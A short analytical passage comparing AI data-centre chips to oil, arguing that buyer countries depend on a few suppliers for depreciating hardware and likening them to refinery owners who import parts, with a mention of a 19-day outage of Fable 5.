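Chips differ from oil in a way that should worry the countries that buy them. Saudi Arabia owned oil that the rest of the world needed, and it stayed in the ground until somebody pumped it. A country that buys a data centre has chips that lose value every year whether or not it uses them, and it has to go back to the same few suppliers for new ones. The buyer is more like a country that owns a refinery and imports the parts. If that country has trained its own operators and stored enough spares, it can keep the refinery running through a boycott of a few years, which is much longer than the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable.
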